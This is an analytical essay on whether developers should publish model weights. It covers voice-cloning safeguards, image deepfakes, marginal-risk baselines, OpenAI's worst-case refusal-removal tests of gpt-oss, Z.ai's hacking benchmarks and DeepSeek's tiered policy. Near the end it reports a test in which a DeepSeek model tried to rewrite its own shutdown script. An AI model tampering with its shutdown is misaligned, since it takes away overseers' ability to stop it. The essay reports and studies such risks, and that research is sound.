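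Microsoft's decisions are harder to reconcile. Its page for VALL-E 2 still said in July 2026 that the company had no plans for a product. But on 25 August 2025 Microsoft had openly published VibeVoice-TTS, another speech model, which could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers. It removed the code eleven days later, after finding people using the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), which does not describe the misuse. An earlier version of the notice said that Microsoft had disabled the project until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible", but no developer could guarantee that for a model people had already downloaded. Other people had copied the weights, and a Hugging Face page, also titled *VibeVoice*, offers one such copy and thanks the user who re-uploaded it.

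That December, Microsoft published a smaller VibeVoice model for real-time speech. This time it supplied the voices already processed, partly "to mitigate deepfake risks", and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact its staff. People could therefore download the model without getting a ready-made way to input a stranger's voice, which suggests that Microsoft had learned from the August release.

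Microsoft was already selling voice cloning to approved customers of its Azure cloud service before it announced VALL-E 2, and the same limited-access scheme now covers a newer model, MAI-Voice-2. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (June 2026) reports that in tests across 11 languages, listeners preferred the model's speech in 45.5% of comparisons and real recordings in 44%, with the rest tied. According to Microsoft's *MAI Voice 2 Model Card*, customers who want to clone a voice must apply for access and then upload the speaker's recorded consent with the sample. Microsoft claims that these measures make unlicensed cloning impossible. The Consumer Reports tests are a reason to doubt this claim, though Microsoft's vetting of customers adds an obstacle that a tick-box alone does not.

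The consent step matches what Microsoft had recommended for VALL-E 2. But the launch post for MAI-Voice-2 does not mention the earlier model or explain why only the newer one was fit to sell. Microsoft probably released it because the commercial service had vetting and consent checks, not because it had found that voice cloning had become less dangerous.

In November 2023, Meta gave Audiobox, the successor to Voicebox, to hand-picked researchers under a research-only licence. Meta's *Audiobox* (2023) also describes a public demonstration with an inaudible watermark and a voice check. To add a voice, users had to read aloud a prompt that changed every few moments, which made it hard to use an existing recording of someone else. Meta had withdrawn the demonstration by February 2026 and gave no reason in its notice.

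By then Meta had taken up voice cloning commercially. In July 2025 it bought the cloning company PlayAI (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Acquires AI Startup That Generates Human-Sounding Voices*). PlayAI, formerly PlayHT, was one of the four companies whose safeguards Consumer Reports had criticised that spring. In August Meta began letting creators on Facebook and Instagram dub their videos between English and Spanish in an imitation of their own voices (McKay, *Instagram and Facebook Can Now Clone, Dub and Lip-Sync Your Voice*). By July 2026 it had added five more languages on Instagram (Kata, 2026, *Meta Expands AI Voice Translation for Reels to 5 New Languages*). A dubbing tool is much less useful to an impostor than a general cloning model, because it translates what someone has already said on video rather than speaking any text the user types.

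### Voice weights in 2026

While these companies were building consent checks, other developers published voice-cloning models without them. In January 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released its Qwen3-TTS models under a licence that allows commercial use. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes cloning a voice from three seconds of audio. It reports that the cloned voices were closer to the original speaker than those produced by two commercial services, MiniMax and ElevenLabs, in all ten languages tested. Alibaba's team said it had released the models to support research and development.

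The *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026), which describes another open model, warns of fraud, disinformation and the copying of voices without consent. Meta had cited much the same risks in 2023 as its reason for withholding Voicebox, but the T5Gemma-TTS developers published their model so that others could reproduce and extend the research. The report urges anyone building a product to consider watermarks, consent checks and limits on deployment, which leaves the safeguards to users, including fraudsters who have no reason to add them.

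In March 2026, the French company Mistral released its Voxtral speech model without the part needed to clone voices. Anyone can download the model, which comes with 20 preset voices, according to Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*. vLLM's guide to running the model, also titled *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, explains that attempts at cloning fail because the download lacks the encoder, which turns a recording into something the model can imitate. Mistral offered customised voices through its own paid platform.

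Leaving out the encoder makes impersonation harder, though a skilled user might be able to train a replacement. It also gives customers a reason to pay. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* reported that Mistral had let businesses use its earlier Voxtral models freely but licensed the new weights for non-commercial use only. That restriction does nothing to prevent fraud, and it suggests that Mistral left out the encoder at least partly for revenue. Mistral has since replaced the model with Voxtral Mini TTS 3, according to its *Voxtral TTS* page.

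### From DALL-E 2 to video

Developers of image generators had split in a similar way earlier. In April 2022 OpenAI opened DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, to a limited group of users, after removing explicit images from its training data. In May Google announced a rival, Imagen, but released neither the code nor a public demonstration. It cited possible misuse and the social biases and offensive material in Imagen's training data.

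In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. Its licence prohibited harmful uses, but users could switch off the filter for explicit images by editing the code. About five weeks later OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2, saying that it had improved its filters. The timing is consistent with a response to competition, but OpenAI's experience with early users could also have justified the decision. Google began selling access to Imagen models in 2023, with an invisible watermark in the images.

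Among the leading video generators of 2025, Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 were offered as hosted services, while Alibaba published the weights of Wan 2.1 and 2.2. Sora 2 let people record themselves and decide who could put them in videos. This consent procedure did not protect the dead, and in October 2025 OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after users made disrespectful ones and his estate complained. In February 2026 the Chinese company ByteDance promised stronger safeguards for its hosted generator Seedance 2.0 after film studios objected to videos of their characters and of real actors. Alibaba could not add safeguards to copies of Wan that people had already downloaded.

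### Whether open release adds harm

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that this difference mattered more for images and voices than for text. Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* describes a review they carried out with other researchers, which found very little evidence that open language models helped malicious users more than closed models, or even tools without AI, did. In one RAND exercise, for instance, people with access to open models did no better at planning biological attacks than people with only the internet.

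They reached a different conclusion about image and voice generators, where they thought open models had already been shown to pose significant extra risk. People had widely used offshoots of Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent. When people used a closed Microsoft tool to make nude images of the singer Taylor Swift, Microsoft quickly fixed the tool, but nobody could do the same for people's own copies of Stable Diffusion.

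*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models adapted to depict particular people, most of them on the site Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Making one could take as few as 20 pictures of the target and 15 minutes on suitable hardware. The variants depended on open weights, mainly those of Stable Diffusion and a later model called Flux. The download count is a poor measure of harm because a user can make thousands of images with one download or none at all, and some variants were not meant for sexual images.

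A hosted model can also do great damage if its developer does not use its control over the model. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photographs so that women appeared undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The number of victims is unknown because the group included images of people in underwear and swimwear and did not separate altered photographs of real people from scenes that Grok had invented. After an enormous number of images had appeared, xAI used its control of the service to limit image generation on X to paying subscribers, and then to block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

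The evidence about voices is weaker. Consumer Reports says that scammers have used artificial voices to pose as relatives in distress, and Fortune described the fake Biden robocalls that reached thousands of voters before New Hampshire's 2024 primary. These cases show that people misuse voice cloning, but not how often fraud occurs or how much money is lost. Added harm is also hard to attribute to open weights when hosted services accepted a ticked box as proof of consent. Narayanan and Kapoor included voice generators in their claim, but all their examples were of images.

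Despite their evidence of extra risk, they did not favour restricting releases. Image generators had become so cheap to train and run that they thought there were too many potential wrongdoers to police. They preferred action against misuse, such as pressure on the platforms that spread sexual images. This view is reasonable for a field with many developers, but it is less persuasive as a reason for any one developer to publish its best model, since a more realistic or easier-to-use model can still lead to more victims.

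### Rules outside the safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks rarely cover these harms, which affect one person or family at a time, though thousands of cases may cause more suffering in total than a single large accident. A capability threshold would also do little unless it measured improvements, because the basic ability has been public for years.

Developers instead rely on usage policies, consent checks, watermarks and limits on who may upload a voice or face. They can choose these measures product by product, which helps explain why, within about two years, Microsoft could withhold VALL-E 2, publish VibeVoice and sell MAI-Voice-2. Consumer Reports thinks companies with minimal safeguards may already be breaking consumer-protection law.

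Legislators have mostly dealt with sexual images. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommended, although victims must discover an image before they can request its removal.

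The European Union has gone further and banned "nudification" apps, which turn pictures of clothed people into nudes. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Legislators added the ban to the EU's AI Act through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which The National Law Review described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

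Regulators can act much more easily against a company that sells such an app than against someone running an altered copy of Stable Diffusion at home. Removing the apps could still prevent much abuse, because many people who would upload a classmate's photograph to a website would not install and adapt a model themselves.

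## Deciding whether to publish weights

Before publishing a language model's weights, a developer has to find out what someone could do with the model after removing its refusals and training it further. The developer then has to judge how much this adds to what that person could already do, and whether the resulting risk is tolerable. If it isn't, the developer can wait, change the model or offer hosted access instead. Testing an altered model is laborious, but developers know roughly how to do it. They agree much less on what to compare it with.

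### Marginal risk and its baseline

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm if the developer publishes the model minus the baseline, which is the expected harm if the developer doesn't. Nobody can measure either amount directly, so developers compare test scores and use the difference as a rough guide.

Suppose a test consists of 100 steps in some harmful project, and a moderately skilled person can complete 20 of them with textbooks and a search engine. With the best open-weight model, the same person completes 50. With the best closed model, the person would complete 65 if it answered everything, but completes only 45 because its safeguards block many answers. A developer now wants to publish the weights of a new model that would let the person complete 55 once someone has removed its refusals.

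| Baseline | Steps completed without the new model | Change with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | +35 |
| Best open-weight model | 50 | +5 |
| Best closed model, if it answered everything | 65 | −10 |
| Best closed model, with working safeguards | 45 | +10 |

The new model is the same in every row, but its developer could describe it as a large new danger or no danger at all, depending on the baseline. The fairest baseline for measuring what the release itself would change is the best tool an attacker can already get, which here is the open-weight model at 50. Comparing the new model with an unrestricted closed model makes it look too safe, because attackers can't use the closed model without its restrictions. The no-AI baseline measures how much AI as a whole has helped attackers, and it is close to the fixed baselines in Google's and OpenAI's frameworks.

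With a moving baseline, small increases can add up to a dangerous one over several releases. Suppose every developer publishes any model that adds no more than five steps to what attackers can complete with the best open-weight model. The first release could take attackers from 50 steps to 55, and the second to 60. By the sixth, they could complete 80 steps, even though every release had passed. If the project needs 75 steps to succeed, the fifth release makes it possible, although it added no more than the others. A rule that allowed ten steps above the original 50 would have stopped the third release, at 65. That would have kept attackers at 60 steps, though the third developer could fairly complain that two rivals had already used up the allowance.

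Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has shifted the appropriate threshold for release. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the developer Z.ai produced the guide jointly. The guide also notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with any baseline.

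If a rival is certain to publish an equally capable model in three months, a release today only brings the harm forward by three months. But if the rival reasons the same way, both companies publish early because each expects the other to.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published an unusually detailed assessment of this kind in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Chief executive Sam Altman had announced the plan in March, but in July the company postponed the release indefinitely over security concerns, according to heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

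In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the worst that a capable attacker could do with the larger model after altering it. They assumed that the attacker had machine-learning expertise, could collect specialist data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then trained versions of the model to almost never refuse requests and to perform as well as possible in biology or hacking. They did not train a version for AI research, where they thought the model was far from OpenAI's High threshold.

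OpenAI's researchers compared the results with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared them with one closed model, OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below High for both biology and hacking. This was a fairly demanding comparison, because gpt-oss would probably have looked safer next to ChatGPT agent, a newer product that OpenAI had begun treating as High in biology.

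In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, and lower than o3 on OpenAI's other tests. It was generally the strongest of the four open-weight models. Its lead was clearest on a new test of fixing mistakes in laboratory procedures, though it still did worse than human experts. On a set of long written questions about biological threats, its difference from the other three open-weight models was within the margin of error. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests, on which the altered model was on average about level with o3 and three to five points better than R1-0528.

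*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites Wallace and colleagues for the claim that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on the tacit-knowledge test, but they reported that the altered model scored one point above o3. Zhang may have had an unaltered version in mind. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) does put o3 first on this test, but it used the final release version. Wallace and colleagues tested a slightly earlier one, and they warn that the two sets of numbers are not exactly comparable. The discrepancy matters little in practice, because a gap of about one point is too small to show that either model is more dangerous.

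Extra training in hacking hardly helped. The altered model scored slightly higher than the original on professional-level puzzles from hacking contests, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the model was still three points behind o3. None of the models could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures came from weak general skills. For example, the models managed time badly or gave up on a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

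OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered versions did not reach High in biology or hacking. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, and OpenAI published the weights.

This decision followed measured capability more closely than most of those described so far. OpenAI also had METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang check the method. These outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked most urgent.

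The assessment also shows how much the answer can depend on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, the only one of the three open-weight rivals that SecureBio tested. While OpenAI was still deciding, Alibaba and Moonshot released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that both were competitive with the altered gpt-oss in biology. Their release reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss without making the model itself any safer, so postponing the release of gpt-oss helped OpenAI's case, whether or not the company intended it to.

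Wallace and colleagues did not alter the rival models in the same way, so they probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead. They also warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of open releases could raise capabilities to High or Critical even if no single release made a clear jump. They thought that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and that releasing models safely would then require new methods.

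OpenAI had already tried one such method, reducing the biology in the training data. It roughly halved several biological datasets and filtered out some hazardous material, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been halved. Tse and colleagues are more optimistic about filtering, citing recent studies in which models that had never learned hazardous material resisted harmful retraining far better than models that developers had tried to fix afterwards. The two findings are compatible because halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than leaving material out, as Arc did with viruses when it trained Evo 2. Even a thoroughly filtered model can use dangerous information that a user gives it.

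### What other developers publish

Wallace and colleagues objected that earlier reports, including those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated potential harm from how often a model refused unsafe requests. The refusal rate is useful to a company building an app on the model, but it is a poor measure of what an attacker could do after removing the refusals.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found that practice varied widely. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, though the framework did not require Meta to disclose one. Mistral had described how it moderated what users typed but had not tested for dangerous capabilities. They concluded that one company could freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous. The paper dates from July 2025, and Meta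 or Mistral may have changed its practice since.

Some of the public evidence about Alibaba's and Moonshot's models comes from competitors. OpenAI measured the biological abilities of Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 for its own purposes in 2025, and Z.ai published hacking scores for their successors, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, in August 2026. Competitors' tests can be sound, but they usually come after the model's release and do not show why the developer thought the release was safe.

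Governments have a similar problem with timing. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, finished assessing it on 8 July, when the weights had already been public for three weeks. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. It put the model's hacking ability at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2, and its overall ability at the level of GPT-5.2, released six months before.

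The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own programming test, which the models could not have seen in training. A developer that picks familiar benchmarks may therefore underestimate closed models' lead. If the developer assesses marginal risk by comparing its model with closed ones, that error makes the release look riskier than it is.

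### GLM-5.3

Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use it in the meantime. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights.

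Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives the scores behind that judgement. CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, and ExploitBench measures how far they get in turning flaws into working attacks.

| Model | Weights | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open after a delay | 84.5 | 54.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 83.8 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 83.6 | 76.5 |

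On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 was about level with the closed models and with a recent version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which scored 83.3. It also roughly matched the score Anthropic had reported in April for Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public, although the two companies ran the test differently. By this measure, releasing GLM-5.3 added little to what was already available. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as Z.ai's previous model, but well below the best closed models.

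The relevant comparison depends on what attackers can get from the closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI try to stop ordinary customers from using their models to develop exploits. If those safeguards usually work, a criminal who can't pass the companies' vetting gains a lot from GLM-5.3, even though Fable 5 is much stronger. The last row of the worked example shows this situation.

OpenAI's researchers found that further training barely improved the hacking skills of gpt-oss, perhaps because their hacking data was limited or because the model lacked the general skills to benefit. Z.ai had a better model and trained it more extensively. It built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and further training alone more than doubled the score. A worst-case test therefore estimates what a particular team can achieve with the methods available at the time, and people who download the weights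 can keep working on them as methods improve. Few attackers could match Z.ai's resources, but some states probably could.

Z.ai wrote that hacking ability had emerged faster than it expected as it scaled up this training. Axios reported that the company had specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both can be true, since a company can train a model for a skill and still be surprised by how much it learns. But calling the ability "emergent" plays down the fact that the developer trained for it deliberately.

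*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of testing with its partners. The card gives hacking scores but reports no biological tests, and it does not say what the partners found or what result would have led Z.ai to wait longer. OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using the companies' most capable hacking models, whereas Z.ai planned from the start to restrict the weights only temporarily. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people changed or used the published model.

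Z.ai said that its models had identified 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Two weeks is long enough to fix some of these, but too short for most organisations to strengthen their defences against flaws that other people will later find with the model.

### The case for openness and the case against

Elizabeth Seger and co-authors argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first. They accepted that openness had benefits but thought developers could pursue many of them in other ways. Supporters of open weights doubt that these alternatives work as well, though their objection is stronger for some benefits than for others.

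One of the better arguments for publishing weights is that it allows outside scrutiny. Tse and colleagues point out that some research on how models work and how to make them safe requires access to the weights, which a hosted service normally does not give. With the weights, outsiders can also check a developer's claims without its permission and test the model with the same tools an attacker would use. A developer could instead give the weights only to vetted researchers and auditors, but it would then be choosing its own critics and might overlook a small university group that would have found a serious problem.

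Open weights also make research and new products cheaper. People can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect, or run it on their own machines when they can't send patient records to an outside service. But most of this work doesn't need a frontier model. Tse and colleagues would apply their strictest checks only to open-weight models that approach or match the best available in a hazardous field, so most open models would be unaffected.

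Supporters also see open weights as a check on the power of a few companies and governments. Restricted access is a poor substitute for this purpose because the developer can withdraw it. The main limitation is cost, since running or retraining a model as large as GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, takes a lot of hardware. Tse and colleagues argue that, for this reason, the danger from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. The cost also limits how many people gain real independence from large companies, although many more can use the model through a hosting firm of their choice.

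The high cost of removing a model's safeguards is only partial protection against misuse, because a professional team can remove them once and publish the result. Everyone else can then use that version without knowing how to make it. A developer that tests only what an unskilled person could do alone will miss this risk.

A 2026 incident clearly illustrated the argument about resilience. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company wanted AI help to investigate, but the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. Restricted access for defenders is meant to solve this problem, but it helps only those approved before an attack begins.

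Attackers benefit as well. The same month Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Zhang cites early polling in which experts increasingly expected AI to favour attackers over defenders, at least in the short term. An attacker needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. If that is right, giving everyone the same tool at the same time helps attackers more at first, even if defenders eventually catch up.

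The main argument of those who oppose publishing the strongest models is that publication can't be undone. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If a test wrongly suggests that a model is safe, a developer that has already published the weights can only warn people.

Taken strictly, Krueger's point would rule out publishing any capable model, including many that people have used for years without disaster. Özcan and colleagues reply that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence that stronger models will be safe. Past experience helps in judging a model that is only slightly better than its predecessors, but it helps much less when a new model can do something that no earlier open model could.

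Another common defence of a release is that someone else would publish an equivalent model anyway. This argument is convincing when the equivalent already exists, but the first developer to publish at a new level of capability can't use it, because its own release changes the baseline for everyone after it.

### Tiered release

Several recent proposals seek alternatives to publishing everything or nothing. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on credible evidence that a developer can manage the risks, rather than on ideology or commercial pressure. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. DeepSeek published its own three-tier policy on 3 December 2026.

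DeepSeek's policy requires separate approvals for hosting a model and publishing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones. A Chinese news report, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), details the policy's tiers.

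| Proposal | Publish | Publish only on conditions | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | Green: the risk is broadly acceptable even if people alter the model maliciously | Yellow: stage the release, give access to vetted users, or host the model while assessing it | Red: the model crosses one of the lines for unacceptable harm set in a companion framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI |
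| DeepSeek | L1: weaker than the best open-weight model, and passes the safety tests | L2: at least equal to the best open-weight model but weaker than the closed frontier; needs further analysis, safeguards and committee approval | L3: at least equal to the closed frontier, unless analysis finds a sufficient safety margin |

Tse and colleagues propose zones based on risk, and they think an open-weight model should cross a given threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Attackers have more opportunities once the weights are public, and the developer can do less about them. They also think the right threshold depends on how well society can withstand an attack, so a model that is too dangerous today might be acceptable once hospitals and power companies have better defences. This is sensible, but they leave the choice of zone to an overall judgement, so two careful developers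 could put the same model in different zones.

DeepSeek's tiers are easier to apply because they depend on comparisons with other models, but a model's tier can change as rivals release new ones. The imaginary model that took an attacker to 55 steps would be in L2, since the best open-weight model reached 50 and the best closed one 65. If a rival then published a model that reached 56, DeepSeek's would drop to L1 and no longer need the committee's approval. The policy has some protection against this drift, because even an L1 model must pass safety tests and DeepSeek says it will not release any model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable. How much this protects depends on how demanding the tests are.

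Before publishing any model, DeepSeek tests it without the filters that protect its hosted service, since people who download the model won't have them. This is more informative than counting refusals on the filtered service, but less demanding than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, for which OpenAI trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible.

An outside assessment had recently shown how much the filters matter. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to examine a version of V4-Pro, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). ChinaTechNews reports that in one of Concordia's tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them. The guide that Concordia wrote with Z.ai leaves out loss of control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The shutdown test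 is at least some evidence that it could, so DeepSeek's decision to include the risk looks better.

For models in the yellow zone, most of the options that Tse and colleagues list postpone open release or replace it with something narrower. Their example of a staged release is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, but Z.ai helped write the guide and was describing its own conduct. Staging lets a developer stop if its partners find something alarming. Once the developer publishes the weights, however, it faces the same risks as if it had published them on the first day, apart from whatever defenders fixed in the meantime. If a developer instead lets only approved users download the weights, one of them could leak a copy.

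DeepSeek's ethics committee must approve the release of weights for models at L2 or above. It has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the company's safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. People who build and sell the models therefore help decide whether they are safe to publish. DeepSeek has promised a model card with every general-purpose release. But for an L3 model, the policy requires only an internal record of the safety margin, so DeepSeek may publish a model as strong as the best closed models without showing outsiders the analysis that justified it.

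## Whether commercial interest explains the decisions

DeepSeek's policy makes it hardest to publish a model that matches the best closed ones. A company might write such a rule because it fears misuse, since a model at the frontier can do things that no downloadable model can. A company might also write it because it wants to give its models away while it is behind and charge for them once it catches up. Much of the argument about developers' motives relies on behaviour that fits both explanations.

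### What each explanation predicts

| Situation | If danger and safeguards drive decisions | If commercial interest drives decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies have similar models and safeguards | They offer similar access | The company with less to sell is more open |
| A company catches up with the leaders | It closes a model only if tests show a new hazard | It closes its best model whatever the tests show |
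| Safeguards improve | Access widens | Access stays the same until widening it pays |
| A rival releases an equivalent model | Access may widen, because the marginal risk has fallen | Access widens, because waiting no longer pays |

A rival's release doesn't help outsiders tell whether safety or commercial interest explains a company's decision. Nor does the leading companies' usual practice of hosting their best model and charging for it, because that model is normally both their most dangerous and their most valuable. Outsiders learn more when a company keeps a model closed even though it adds little danger, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 3, or gives up revenue over a hazard that its rivals tolerate.

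Another problem with the commercial explanation is that open models can also serve a company's commercial interests. In its 2024 comment to the US government, OpenAI listed brand, recruiting and attracting outside developers among the reasons companies invest in open models. If both opening and closing a model can count as commercial, the explanation is useful only when it lets us predict which one a company will choose.

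### OpenAI from GPT-3 to gpt-oss

OpenAI launched its first product, an API for GPT-3, in 2020. The company said then that sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. It also said that an API made it easier to respond to misuse. With an API, it said, it could broaden access over time, but it could not adjust access to an open-source model that turned out to have harmful uses.

The argument about misuse applies to almost any model, yet OpenAI went on to publish the weights of CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. It offered its flagship models only through the API and ChatGPT. OpenAI's own risk ratings give little support to the idea that it withheld the flagships because they were more capable and therefore more dangerous. In the same 2024 comment, the company wrote that losing a hosted service's safeguards had "limited consequences"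 for the time being, since even its most capable models did not rate as especially risky. It had tested whether GPT-4 helped people create biological threats and found no significant marginal risk.

By its own assessment, OpenAI was not withholding GPT-4's weights to prevent a catastrophe. It could point to a lesser danger from state-backed hackers, whose accounts it could close only because it hosted the model. It also had a commercial interest in protecting a very successful product.

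In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications" of large models as reasons for leaving out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, quotes Sutskever's prediction that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI "is just not wise".

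OpenAI's choice of what to leave out fits Sutskever's ranking, since knowing how many chips it used would help a rival but not a fraudster. There is still a safety argument for the secrecy, because a rival that knew how the model was made might build an equally strong one and safeguard it less well.

OpenAI's return to open weights followed a commercial shock. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, and a week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value. Within days, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source. The company published gpt-oss that August after a careful safety assessment, which explains why OpenAI thought it could publish the model but not why it wanted to. Two days later, it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept the weights private. Publishing a model weaker than the flagship is less dangerous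 and also costs the company less in lost sales.

### Meta's reversals

Meta has changed its policy more than once. It announced its first Llama model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers and officials who applied. By 3 March someone had leaked them. Meta at first tried to get the copies taken down, but on 18 July it published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download, according to Björkegren's history of the period.

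In a public letter in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended releasing Llama openly on both safety and business grounds. He argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. He also wrote that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed technology, and that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue because, unlike some developers, it did not sell access to its models.

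A year later, however, Zuckerberg wrote in a July 2025 letter that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. At the time, Meta was rebuilding its AI work around an expensive new laboratory. The laboratory produced its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, and Meta did not release the model's weights.

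Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, an essay by a business analyst, judged Muse Spark competitive but short of the state of the art. Zuckerberg's warning was about superintelligence, which Muse Spark plainly was not. A test result showing that the model was safe to host but unsafe to publish would justify Meta's choice. Without such a result, the commercial explanation fits better, because Meta became less open as it tried to rejoin the leading developers.

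However, Stratechery had considered Meta's commercial interests and recommended the opposite, that Meta publish Muse as it had published Llama. The essay argued that a strong free model would push down the prices Anthropic and OpenAI charge for access to their models and leave them competing harder for chips. Meta earns its money from advertising and had no cloud business to damage. Meta may have seen its interests differently, for instance because it hoped to sell access or did not want to give rivals the product of so much spending. But anyone who explains the decision that way is inferring the motive from the decision itself.

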